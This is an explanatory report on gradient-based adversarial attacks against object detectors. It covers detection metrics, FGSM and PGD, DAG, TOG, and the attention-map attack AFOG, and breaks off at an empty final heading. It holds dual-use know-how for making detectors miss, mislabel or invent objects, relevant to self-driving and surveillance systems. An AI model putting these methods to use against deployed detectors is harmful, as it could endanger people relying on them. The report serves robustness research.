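# Attention-guided adversarial attacks on multi-object image detectors

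## Object detectors and gradient-based attacks

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking its location. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots rely on it. An adversarial attack on a detector is a small, computed change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the detector miss, misplace or mislabel objects, or report objects that are not there. Most such attacks follow a gradient, which measures how the detector's error changes with each pixel value. An attention-guided attack also uses a map of weights that strengthens the change in some parts of the image and weakens it in others. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), an attack that learns such a map together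 with the change itself.

The detectors, the scoring rules and the ordinary gradient attack predate the attention map. Saying that a map helps means that it improves on the ordinary attack, as measured by those rules.

### What a detector returns, and when it is right

An object detector returns a list of the objects it finds in an image. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score. The list can have any length, whereas an image classifier gives a single answer for the whole image. Images in COCO, the dataset used for most recent results, contain 7.7 objects on average, according to *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

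To judge a predicted box $b$, evaluators compare it with a box $B$ that a human annotator drew. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B,b)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(B\cap b)}{\mathrm{area}(B\cup b)}$$

Suppose an annotated car fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a square of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, the union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The detection is correct at the common threshold of 0.5 if the label is also right. A shift of 40 pixels leaves an overlap of 6,000 and a union of 14,000, so the IoU drops to 0.43 and the detection counts as wrong, even if its label and confidence stay the same. An attack can therefore succeed by moving the box alone. Yahn and colleagues count an attack on an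 object as successful if the IoU falls below the threshold or the class is wrong.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. To score a detector on a whole test set, evaluators take one class at a time, sort its detections from all images by confidence, and recompute precision and recall as they go down the list. A second box on the same object counts as a false detection. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, gives an example with 24 detections and 15 real objects, at an IoU threshold of 0.3. The most confident detection is correct, so precision starts at 1 and recall at 1/15. Over the full list, 7 detections are correct and 17 are not, so precision ends at 0.29 and recall at 0.47. Average precision (AP) summarizes the precision-recall curve in one number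 by averaging the best precision available at or beyond each recall level. The example's AP is 26.84 out of 100 with 11 evenly spaced recall levels and 24.56 with every point on the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

False boxes don't lower AP if they have less confidence than every correct detection. In Padilla's example, the lowest-confidence correct detection is at 18%, and fifty more false boxes below it would leave both AP scores unchanged. An attack that adds false objects therefore lowers mAP only if their boxes have higher confidence than some correct detections.

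PASCAL VOC and COCO compute mAP differently. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with twenty classes, uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, and its 2007 edition averages over 11 recall levels, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains. COCO has 80 classes. Its main score uses 101 recall levels and averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains the calculation step by step. The car box with an IoU of 0.67 meets the VOC threshold but only four of COCO's ten. In figures that Padilla and colleagues collected for COCO images, the detector YOLOv3 scores 33.0 by the COCO average and 57.9 at the single threshold of 0.5. Some software prints mAP as a fraction of 1, while Detectron2, a widely used detection library, prints it on a scale from 0 to 100.

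### Convolutional detectors and detection transformers

Until recently, nearly all detectors were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and build up features layer by layer. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each proposal. SSD and YOLO skip the proposal stage and predict boxes and classes in one pass.

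The detector YOLOv3, as described in *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), divides the image into grids at several scales, and each cell produces several candidate boxes from preset shapes called anchors. Each candidate has a centre, a width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. The detector then discards candidates with low confidence and applies non-maximum suppression, which removes boxes that overlap heavily with a more confident one.

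Detection transformers are the newer family of detectors, beginning with DETR (Detection Transformer). *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) divides such a detector into three parts. A backbone network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, one per image region. An encoder lets the tokens exchange information. A decoder then reads the encoder's output with a set of learned queries and outputs the detections as a set, without anchors or non-maximum suppression. Attacks on convolutional detectors usually target region proposals, anchors or objectness scores, but detection transformers have no such dense layer of candidates. Jayasundara and colleagues say this is why the older attacks do much less damage to detection transformers.

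The exchange inside the encoder is self-attention. For $S$ tokens in a matrix $X$, three learned projections give queries $Q=XW_Q$, keys $K=XW_K$ and values $V=XW_V$, and the layer computes

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad O=AV$$

where $d_h$ is the length of each query and key vector. Row $t$ of $A$ holds $S$ positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for position $t$ is the average of all the values under those weights. A token on a dog's head can in this way draw on tokens from its tail, or from the lead in its owner's hand. Each encoder layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. The cost grows with the square of the number of tokens: a grid of 25 by 34 gives 850 tokens and 722,500 weights per head.

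Later detectors such as DINO use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few image locations. The network predicts these locations and their weights from the query, instead of comparing the query with every key, so computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### From one gradient step to many

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows with the errors in the output. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

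Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the parameters and $J(\theta,x,y)$ the loss, and let $g$ be the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixel values. For a small change $\delta$,

$$J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Now allow each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$. The terms of the sum do not interact, so the attacker can maximise each one separately: add $\epsilon$ where the slope is positive, subtract $\epsilon$ where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

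$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The estimated rise in the loss is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, and the method works because this sum has so many terms. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If $|g_i|$ averages only 0.0001 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness), the estimated rise is 2.9. In a cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, a rise of that size divides the probability of the right answer by about 18. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this roughly linear behaviour of networks in very many dimensions.

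A straight-line estimate is good only near $x$, though, and a full-size step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big[x_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_k}J(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big]$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ returns the image to within the permitted distance of the original. If the limit applies to each pixel value, the projection clips each value to its permitted range. For example, with a limit of 8, a value that was originally 120 may range from 112 to 128, so if a step of 2 would take it from 128 to 130, the projection puts it back at 128. Implementations often start from a random point within the limit. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the attacker changes the plus sign to a minus.

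Jayasundara and colleagues run ten steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. Chow and colleagues had used the same settings, rounded to ten steps of 0.008 under a limit of 0.031. Ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel value by 20/255, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit. Both formulas use only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with almost no influence on the loss moves as far in one step as the most influential one. A map of weights lets the step size vary between pixel values.

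Noise generated without gradients is considerably weaker than gradient-based attacks, at least in one test. Song and colleagues added Perlin noise, an artificial texture from computer graphics, to 999 vehicle images from COCO, which lowered the YOLOv5 detector's mAP from 28.9 to 16.4. Gradient-based attacks on other detectors have reduced scores to near zero.

### Budgets and access

The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change the image, and there are three common ways to measure that change. The maximum-change budget ($L_\infty$) caps the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The Euclidean budget ($L_2$) caps the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The pixel-count budget ($L_0$) caps how many pixels change, often as a percentage, but not how much each one changes.

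These budgets allow very different images. Shifting every value of a 640 by 480 image by 8/255 is hard to see, and the change has a Euclidean length of about 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Turning a block of 17 by 17 pixels from black to white gives nearly the same length but produces a white square. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, object to the maximum-change measure because it treats each pixel in isolation and misses how a change affects its neighbourhood or the overall pattern. They control the correlation between the original and the attacked image instead. Two attacks are comparable only under the same kind of budget with the same value, and preferably with the same number of steps.

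The attacker's level of access also matters. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the detector it is tested on, which requires access to that detector's architecture and parameters. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one detector and tests it on another, in the hope that both make similar mistakes. Yahn and colleagues call these victim-based and surrogate-based attacks, respectively. White-box results show how fragile a detector is in the worst case, while the transfer setting applies to an attacker who has no copy of the model.

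### Many objects, one perturbation

FGSM and PGD were developed on classifiers, where an attack has to change only one label per image. When the target is an object detector, a single perturbation has to work against many targets at once.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, took the direct route: they treated each proposed box as a small classification problem and added up the losses. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works on Faster R-CNN. For every proposal $t_n$ with correct class $l_n$ it draws a wrong class $l'_n$ at random, and then lowers

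$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big]$$

where $f_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$. At each iteration DAG keeps only the proposals that the network still classifies correctly, sums their gradients, scales the sum so that the largest change to a pixel value is 0.5 brightness levels, and adds it to the image. It stops when no correct proposal remains, or after 150 iterations. Since the scaling preserves proportions, a pixel value with half the slope moves half as far, so DAG already treats pixels unequally without any map.

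DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. Its only cap comes from running at most 150 iterations of 0.5 brightness levels each, which allows a change of up to 75 levels, far above the limit of 8 used in later attacks. It needed 41 to 47 iterations on average for two of the detectors, and the typical change stayed well under one level, but its scores are not directly comparable with those of attacks that have a strict limit.

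Detectors also posed a problem that classifiers do not have. Their proposals depend on the image, so once DAG has changed the image, the network may propose new boxes and classify those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000 per image. With that many proposals, nearly any new box the network might propose lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. Using more proposals did make the attacks stronger.

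On the VOC 2007 test set, DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone (ZFNet) from 58.70 to 3.61. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the mAP was 58.33, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation, not from its size alone. This result gives only limited support for attention maps, because shuffling changes both the fine pattern and its placement, and the test cannot separate their effects.

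The same perturbations transferred poorly to other detectors. A detector with the same architecture but more training data fell from 61.07 to 22.15, a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone (VGG-16) from 69.14 to 66.01, and R-FCN, another convolutional detector, from 78.06 to 75.87. Adding together perturbations from several networks improved transfer, but the result was still much weaker than a white-box attack.

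TOG (Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient attacks) came three years later and let the attacker choose how the detector fails. Chow and colleagues take the detector's own training loss, which has terms for objectness, location and class, and run PGD on the image towards a false set of target detections. For the vanishing attack, that set is empty. No box is then responsible for any object, so the location and class terms drop out and the remaining objectness term pushes every candidate's score towards zero. The fabrication attack starts from the detector's real output and reverses the sign of the loss, which raises the objectness of empty candidates and fills the image with confident false boxes. The mislabelling attack keeps the boxes and changes their classes, for instance to the class to which the detector assigns the lowest probability. None of these attacks needs human annotations,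 since the detector's output on the clean image can be used instead.

A fourth version, TOG-universal, computes one perturbation that makes objects vanish from any image. The scores are mAP on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (least likely class) | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
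| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

Similar scores in this table can result from opposite failures, because mAP falls both when vanishing destroys recall and when fabrication destroys precision. For the clean COCO score of 54.89, Chow and colleagues probably used the easier convention, an IoU of 0.5, since the score is close to the 57.9 that YOLOv3 gets at that threshold and far from its 33.0 on the COCO average. TOG-universal is white-box by the definition above, because they compute it beforehand with the gradients of the detector they then test, and only the images are new to it. They call it black-box because it needs no gradients at the moment of use. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) adds an untargeted attack to the family, which succeeds if the detector gives any wrong result.

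DAG and TOG do not use attention maps and are no longer the state of the art. Newer attacks include *NumbOD* (2024), which combines spatial and frequency information, and an attack by Pham and colleagues, which confines the noise to the predicted boxes. AFOG followed in 2025, and an attack by Jayasundara and colleagues followed in August 2026.

### Two meanings of attention

These last two attacks involve different kinds of attention, but Yahn and colleagues and Jayasundara and colleagues both use the term "attention map" and write the map as $A$.

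In AFOG, the attention map is part of the attack, not the detector. It is a grid of weights over the image's pixels that multiplies the perturbation, amplifying it in some places and dampening it in others. This report calls it an adversarial attention map. Self-attention inspired Yahn and colleagues, but their map has no queries or keys; the attack sets its values by gradient steps, much as it sets the perturbation. The detector doesn't need to contain attention, and the same map works against a convolutional network such as YOLOv3. If a rule sets the weights instead, as with Pham's restriction to predicted boxes, the map is a fixed map.

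Self-attention is part of the detector, which computes it for each image whether or not there is an attack. Each head in each encoder layer produces one matrix relating the tokens to one another. An attacker can change these matrices only by changing the image.

An attack can use an adversarial attention map without targeting the detector's self-attention, and vice versa. AFOG uses such a map, but its loss covers boxes and classes, not self-attention. Jayasundara and colleagues run ordinary PGD with no map over the pixels, and their loss measures only how far the encoder's self-attention has moved towards a corrupted pattern. A bright patch in an adversarial attention map therefore shows where the attack has strengthened the perturbation, which need not be where the detector's self-attention weights are high.

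## What theory says about where a perturbation should go

Whether an adversarial attention map can strengthen an attack depends first on how the perturbation budget measures change. For a linear loss, the answer follows from a few lines of algebra. Detectors are not linear, and most images contain several objects, so the algebra mainly shows where a map's advantage would have to come from.

### The best change under each budget

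If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, FGSM's signed change already gives the largest estimated increase in the loss, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Even pixel values with small gradients get the full change, because changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Under a Euclidean limit $\rho$, the pixel values share one budget. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i\le\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\le\rho\,\|g\|_2$$

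where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length. The change $\delta=\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$ reaches this bound, so a pixel value with twice the slope should move twice as far.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, cover both cases with one formula. For a limit $\epsilon$ on the $p$-norm, and $q$ defined by $1/p+1/q=1$, the best change is

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

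Setting $p=2$ gives the proportional change. As $p$ grows without bound, the exponent shrinks to zero and the formula becomes FGSM. Setting $p=1$ caps the sum of the absolute changes, and the whole budget then goes to the pixel value with the steepest slope. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) had already derived this last result.

A pixel-count limit restricts how many values change but not how far, so it needs a second limit on size. With a cap of $\epsilon$ per value, the best attack picks the $k$ values with the steepest slopes and moves each by $\epsilon$. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) builds an attack on image classifiers from this rule. It writes the perturbation as a mask multiplied by noise. At each iteration it finds the mask with ones at the $k$ most useful positions and the signed noise of size $\epsilon$, then moves the current mask and noise part of the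 way towards them. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) also learns a mask, but caps the noise only by the valid brightness range, so the room left for change matters as well as the slope. A pixel value at 0.9 out of 1 can rise by only 0.1, however steep its slope.

An image with four pixel values and slopes $g=(4,-2,1,0.5)$ shows the difference:

| Limit | Change | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per value | all four values by 0.03 | 0.225 |
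| 0.03 per value | in proportion to slope, the largest by 0.03 | 0.159 |
| 0.03 per value, two values only | the two steepest by 0.03 | 0.180 |
| Euclidean length 0.06 | all four values by 0.03 | 0.225 |
| Euclidean length 0.06 | in proportion to slope | 0.277 |

The two changes in the last rows have the same Euclidean length, but the proportional one gains 23% more. It moves the first value by 0.052, which would break the per-value limit of 0.03, and the last by 0.007.

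The proportional change gains more when the gradient is more concentrated. Mehouachi and Jabari measure this concentration with a participation ratio, $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The ratio estimates how many pixel values effectively carry the gradient, and here it is 2.65 out of 4. The square root of 2.65/4 is 0.81, which is also 0.225 divided by 0.277. If all slopes were equally steep, the ratio would be 4 and the two changes would be the same.

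### Why a map adds nothing to a linear loss under a per-pixel limit

Suppose an attacker multiplies the signed change by a map of weights $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The estimated rise becomes $\epsilon\sum_i a_i|g_i|$, which is largest when every weight is 1. Weights above 1 would push values past the limit, and the projection would clip them back. So for a linear loss under a per-pixel limit, no weight map does better than leaving the change unweighted. In the four-value example, switching off the two shallow slopes lowers the estimated rise by 0.045 and does not increase the contribution from the other two.

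Under a Euclidean limit, one kind of map helps the signed attack. Weights proportional to $|g_i|$ turn the signed change into the proportional one and raise the gain from 0.225 to 0.277. An attack that uses the raw gradient already has these proportions, so any further weighting lowers the estimated gain. The attack of Pham and colleagues is close to this case. It multiplies the raw gradient by a sum of box masks, so pixels where two predicted boxes overlap get double weight. For small changes, its correlation limit acts much like a Euclidean one, apart from shifts in overall brightness and contrast. By the linear estimate, the masks therefore weaken the attack, whatever their effect on the image's appearance.

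*DPAttack* (2020) plots the gradients of an attack loss for YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, which are larger inside the objects' boxes than outside. This is a sound reason to place patches on the objects when an attack may change only a few pixels, but it does not justify leaving the background alone under a per-pixel limit. If objects covered a fifth of an image and background gradients were on average a quarter as large as those on the objects, the background would still supply half of the total gain, because it has four times as many pixels.

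Imtiaz and colleagues showed how the two limits trade off on a real network, the classifier Inception-v3. When each value could change by up to 100 brightness levels, changing 600 of an image's 268,203 values was enough to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class in every test. With a cap of 10 levels, close to the usual 8, the same result took 5,000 values, which is still under 2% of the image. An attack can therefore succeed while leaving most pixels alone, but it doesn't follow that leaving them alone makes the attack stronger.

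### Curvature and short runs

The linear estimate ignores curvature, the way slopes change as the image changes. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the signed change is the best one up to an error of order $\epsilon^2$. This error can matter even at $\epsilon=8/255$, because small changes to very many pixels add up to a long vector, which can make the constant in front of $\epsilon^2$ large. In the earlier FGSM example, the vector's length is about 30, so a downward curvature of only 0.006 along its direction would cancel the whole estimated rise of 2.9.

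A small interaction between two pixel values shows how curvature can make an attack move a value in the wrong direction. Adding the term $100\,\delta_1\delta_2$ to the four-value loss reduces the gain from the signed change to 0.135. Leaving the second value unchanged gives 0.165, and moving it the other way gives the best result, 0.195. PGD eventually finds this result because it recomputes the slopes, and the slope of the second value changes sign once the first has risen by more than 0.02. With steps of 0.005, though, PGD moves the second value in the wrong direction for four steps and needs 15 steps in total to reach the best result. A ten-step attack stops at 0.170. A map that limited the second value's movement at the start would reduce the number of steps needed.

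In that example the map helps only during the search, and the final perturbation uses the full limit on every value. More generally, Mehouachi and Jabari point out that if the loss is convex over the permitted region, meaning it never curves downward, its maximum lies on the boundary. Under a per-pixel limit, there is always a maximum at a corner of that region, where every value has moved by the full $\epsilon$. They saw such convexity emerge after a few rounds of training, but their models were classifiers for tiny images, trained on attacked examples. A detector's loss may be quite different. Where the loss does curve downward, the best change to a pixel may be smaller than the limit, and a map could then improve the final perturbation too.

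An attention map can also improve a short run simply by making some steps larger. Three steps of 2/255 change a pixel value by at most 6/255, which is below a limit of 8/255. Weights of 4/3 would let pixels reach the limit, but so would a larger step for every pixel. If a map beats PGD in a short run, it must also be compared with PGD using a larger step before the improvement can be attributed to the map.

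### Two objects that need opposite changes

With several objects in the image, a perturbation can raise the total loss a great deal and still leave one object correctly detected. To illustrate this, let the earlier slopes $(4,-2,1,0.5)$ belong to the loss of one object, and give a second object the slopes $(-3,-1,2,0.5)$. These numbers are invented; they do not come from a detector. The objects agree on the direction for the last three pixel values and disagree on the first. The slopes of the summed loss are $(1,-3,3,1)$, and under a limit of 0.03 the options are:

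| First pixel value | Rise for object one | Rise for object two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 0.03 (signed attack on the sum) | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.240 |
| Unchanged | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.210 |
| Lowered by 0.03 | −0.015 | 0.195 | 0.180 |

Here a weight of zero on the first value makes the smaller of the two rises as large as possible. If the first value moves by $t$, the rises are $0.105+4t$ and $0.105-3t$, so any nonzero $t$ brings one of them below 0.105. Whether this balance helps depends on how much each object's loss must rise before its detection fails. The signed attack makes one detection fail whether the required rise is 0.1 or 0.2. The balanced attack makes both fail at 0.1 and neither at 0.2.

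Training a map on the summed loss may not produce this balance. The sum is highest when the first value moves all the way up, so gradient steps on the map would increase the first pixel's weight instead of reducing it to zero. AFOG also updates its map using a loss computed over the whole scene, so any balancing between objects would have to come from changes in the gradients during the attack.

Balancing does not require a map either. *Fast Local Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate gradient for each object category in the image and divides each by its largest absolute entry before adding them and taking the sign. If the two objects in the example belong to different categories, their gradients become $(1,-0.5,0.25,0.125)$ and about $(-1,-0.33,0.67,0.17)$. The first entries cancel, so the first pixel does not change, and each object's loss rises by 0.105. The cancellation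 is exact because both gradients happen to peak at the same pixel. With slightly different numbers, taking the sign would again move that pixel by the full amount in one direction or the other. In an attack with many steps, the direction can alternate, which keeps the pixel near its original value.

Another option is orthogonalisation, which removes from one gradient the part that works against another. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) applies it to painted patterns meant to fool a detector from many angles, where the gradients from different viewpoints conflict. The two gradients in the example also conflict overall, with an inner product of −7.75. Removing the conflicting part from the second gradient leaves $(-1.54,-1.73,2.36,0.68)$, and a small step in that direction leaves the first object's loss unchanged. However, a step along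 the sign of that vector lowers the first object's loss by 0.015.

### Evidence of conflict in detector attacks

Published measurements mostly concern conflict between the detector's tasks, not between objects. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) computed the image gradients of an SSD detector's classification and localisation losses. The two gradients differed in size and often in direction, but attacking either loss damaged both tasks because the two branches share a base network. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) presents a more pessimistic view of defeating both tasks with one loss, and proposes the objectness loss as a link between them.

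Tasks don't have to conflict. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave all its losses the common goal of making objects look like background. Against Faster R-CNN on COCO, attacking classification alone left an mAP of 10.2 at an IoU of 0.5. Adding a loss on box shape lowered it to 4.4, and a loss on position to 2.4. A standard measure of image distortion also rose from 0.62 to 1.20, so some of the extra damage may come from a larger perturbation.

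Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) found in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* that PGD on an SSD detector's total loss often leaves some objects correctly detected. They attributed this to objects or classes that dominate the sum. Cross-entropy can cause this dominance because its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 for an object that the detector still recognises with 99% confidence, and 0.99 for one whose correct class is down to 1%. The attack thus gets most of its direction from objects that the detector already misclassifies.

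Chen and colleagues cap each object's loss at 6, which for cross-entropy corresponds to a probability of 0.25%. Beyond that point the object no longer affects the gradient. They also average the loss within each class before adding up the classes, so that ten chairs do not outweigh one dog. With ten PGD steps and a limit of 8 brightness levels, this balanced attack cut an undefended SSD's mAP on COCO from 45.1 to 0.3, while attacks on the summed classification or localisation loss left about 3. On VOC, whose images contain fewer objects, the balanced attack left 0.6 and the other two left 1.2 and 4.3. This fits the idea that balance matters more in crowded scenes, but the balanced attack also combines both tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from balancing between objects.

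A closer comparison on VOC is between the full method and a version that caps each object's loss without averaging by class. Averaging lowered the remaining mAP from 1.5 to 0.6. The scores for bicycles and potted plants fell from about 9 to nearly zero, but the score for cars rose from 1.0 to 9.2, accounting for three quarters of the remaining mAP. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to large objects. Averaging may also contribute, because it gives each object less weight when its class has many members.

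### Size, context and replacement boxes

Attacks on two objects can conflict only where both detections depend on the same pixels. A detection's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it, and in deep networks this extends well beyond the object's box. The receptive fields of neighbouring objects therefore share many pixels. In a detection transformer, self-attention can connect any two image regions, so attacks on distant objects may also conflict.

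Wide receptive fields also let a background perturbation affect the detection of an object. Li and colleagues report that PGD cut the mAP of Oriented R-CNN, a detector for aerial photographs, from 83.3 to 10.0 at an IoU of 0.5. When they restricted the perturbation to the objects, mAP was 54.4. The background perturbation evidently caused much of the drop, as expected from the linear argument. Aerial images are an extreme case, though, because their objects are often tiny, so restricting the perturbation to them removes most of the perturbed area.

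Object size also matters because a detector may produce dozens of candidate boxes for a large object and only a few for a small one, so a loss summed over candidates gives the large object more weight. To counter this, Li and colleagues choose ten candidates for every object, five by overlap with the true box and five by score. When they attacked all of the roughly 2,000 candidates instead, Faster R-CNN's mAP after the attack rose from 1.5 to 3.1. Attacking only the detector's final boxes was no better, at 3.2. With a small target set, other boxes can also replace the ones attacked, a problem DAG had to guard against.

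Liao and colleagues saw such replacements in CenterNet, a detector that finds each object by its centre point. After they had changed the class of every detected centre, some objects reappeared in almost the same place because the correct class's score had risen at neighbouring points, so they had to attack those points as well. Non-maximum suppression can have a similar effect in other detectors. If an attack lowers the score of the best box, a box it had suppressed may take its place. The set of losses under attack thus changes from step to step, and a map chosen for one set may be unsuitable after the change.

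These mechanisms lead to different predictions about the advantage of a learned map. If the advantage comes from conflict between objects, it should grow with the number of objects and nearly disappear in images with only one. Giving each object equal weight in the loss should then give much the same benefit without a map. If the advantage comes from short runs, PGD should catch up when it gets more steps or a larger step size. An advantage from curvature could remain under both controls, and only experiments on real detectors can show how large it is.

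## How a learned attention map directs the perturbation

AFOG computes its attention map from the same gradient it uses to update the perturbation, so learning the map requires no extra network or training data. Zachary Yahn's project page, *Attenion Attacks on Transformer-based Object Detection*, calls TOG AFOG's predecessor, and AFOG keeps TOG's loop of signed gradient steps.

### The loop

AFOG first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the predictions with a confidence above 0.5, which it treats as correct. If these include a false detection, the attack tries to remove that too, which if anything improves the detector's score.

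The attack then sets up two arrays, the noise $P$ and the map $A$. The noise starts at random values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the map starts at 1 everywhere. AFOG multiplies the two element by element, adds the product to the image and projects the result back to within the perturbation budget:

$$x_{adv}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x+A\odot P\big)$$

Next, the detector processes $x_{adv}$. Yahn and colleagues add a box loss and a class loss, each summed over all the detected objects, with no weighting between the two and no averaging by object or class. Let $J$ be the detector's total error against the reference predictions, which the attack has to raise. Each iteration updates both arrays:

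$$A\leftarrow A+\alpha_A\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial A}\right),\qquad P\leftarrow P+\alpha_P\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ normalises the map's gradient to a standard scale. After ten updates, AFOG multiplies the arrays once more, projects the result, and returns the attacked image.

The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.031, or 8/255. Yahn and colleagues tried several values for the map step $\alpha_A$ on three detection transformers. A value of 0.1 gave the strongest attack on all three, and they used it in every experiment. They give no value for the noise step $\alpha_P$, but Jayasundara and colleagues, who say they follow the same setup, use 2/255.

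### Two gradients from one backward pass

Let $g_i=\partial J/\partial x_{adv,i}$ be the slope of the error at pixel value $i$. As long as the change is within the limit, the projection does nothing and $x_{adv,i}=x_i+A_iP_i$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P_i}=g_iA_i,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial A_i}=g_iP_i$$

One backward pass through the detector yields $g$, and the map's gradient then costs only a multiplication per pixel value.

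As long as the weight $A_i$ is positive, $g_iA_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, so the noise moves in the same direction as in PGD. The weight's gradient is $g_iP_i$, which is positive when the current noise $P_i$ pushes the pixel value in the direction that raises the error. The weight then grows, and it shrinks if the noise pushes the other way. If one weight covers all three colour channels of a pixel, its gradient is the sum of three such products, which may partly cancel.

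The map update can keep the relative sizes of the gradients, which the signed noise update discards. When it does, a pixel value with twice the gradient of another and the same noise gets twice the change in weight. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) argues that discarding these sizes may weaken PGD, and AFOG's map could restore some of the lost information. It is unclear how much this helps, because the same paper also cites earlier experiments in which signed gradients clearly beat raw ones in a single-step attack.

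The map does more than scale each new step. Let $s$ be the sign of $g_i$ and $n$ the normalised map gradient, and suppose that the normalisation preserves signs. If $A'$ and $P'$ are the values after an update, the perturbation at that pixel value has changed by

$$A'P'-AP=s\,\big(\alpha_PA'+\alpha_A|n||P|\big)$$

The term $\alpha_PA'$ is PGD's step multiplied by the new weight. The other term comes from rescaling the existing noise. It always points in the direction that raises the error, because the weight rises if that noise helps the attack and falls if the noise hinders it. The map therefore acts much like an adaptive step size for each pixel.

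This also makes AFOG's early steps longer on average. The noise is random at the start, so about half the weights rise and half fall, and the average weight stays near 1, but the rescaling term is positive everywhere. If all normalised gradients had size 1, this term would add about 0.0016 to an average step of 0.0078, or 20%. Some of the map's benefit might therefore come from the longer steps, which PGD could also take.

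Other attacks adapt the step size without an attention map. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) uses gradients accumulated over earlier iterations to set the step sizes of an attack on classifiers. The accumulated gradients put the steps on a common scale, so the attack drops the sign function. AFOG keeps the sign function for the noise and compares the current gradient with the current noise, which reflects both past gradients and the random start.

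### A worked example with two pixels

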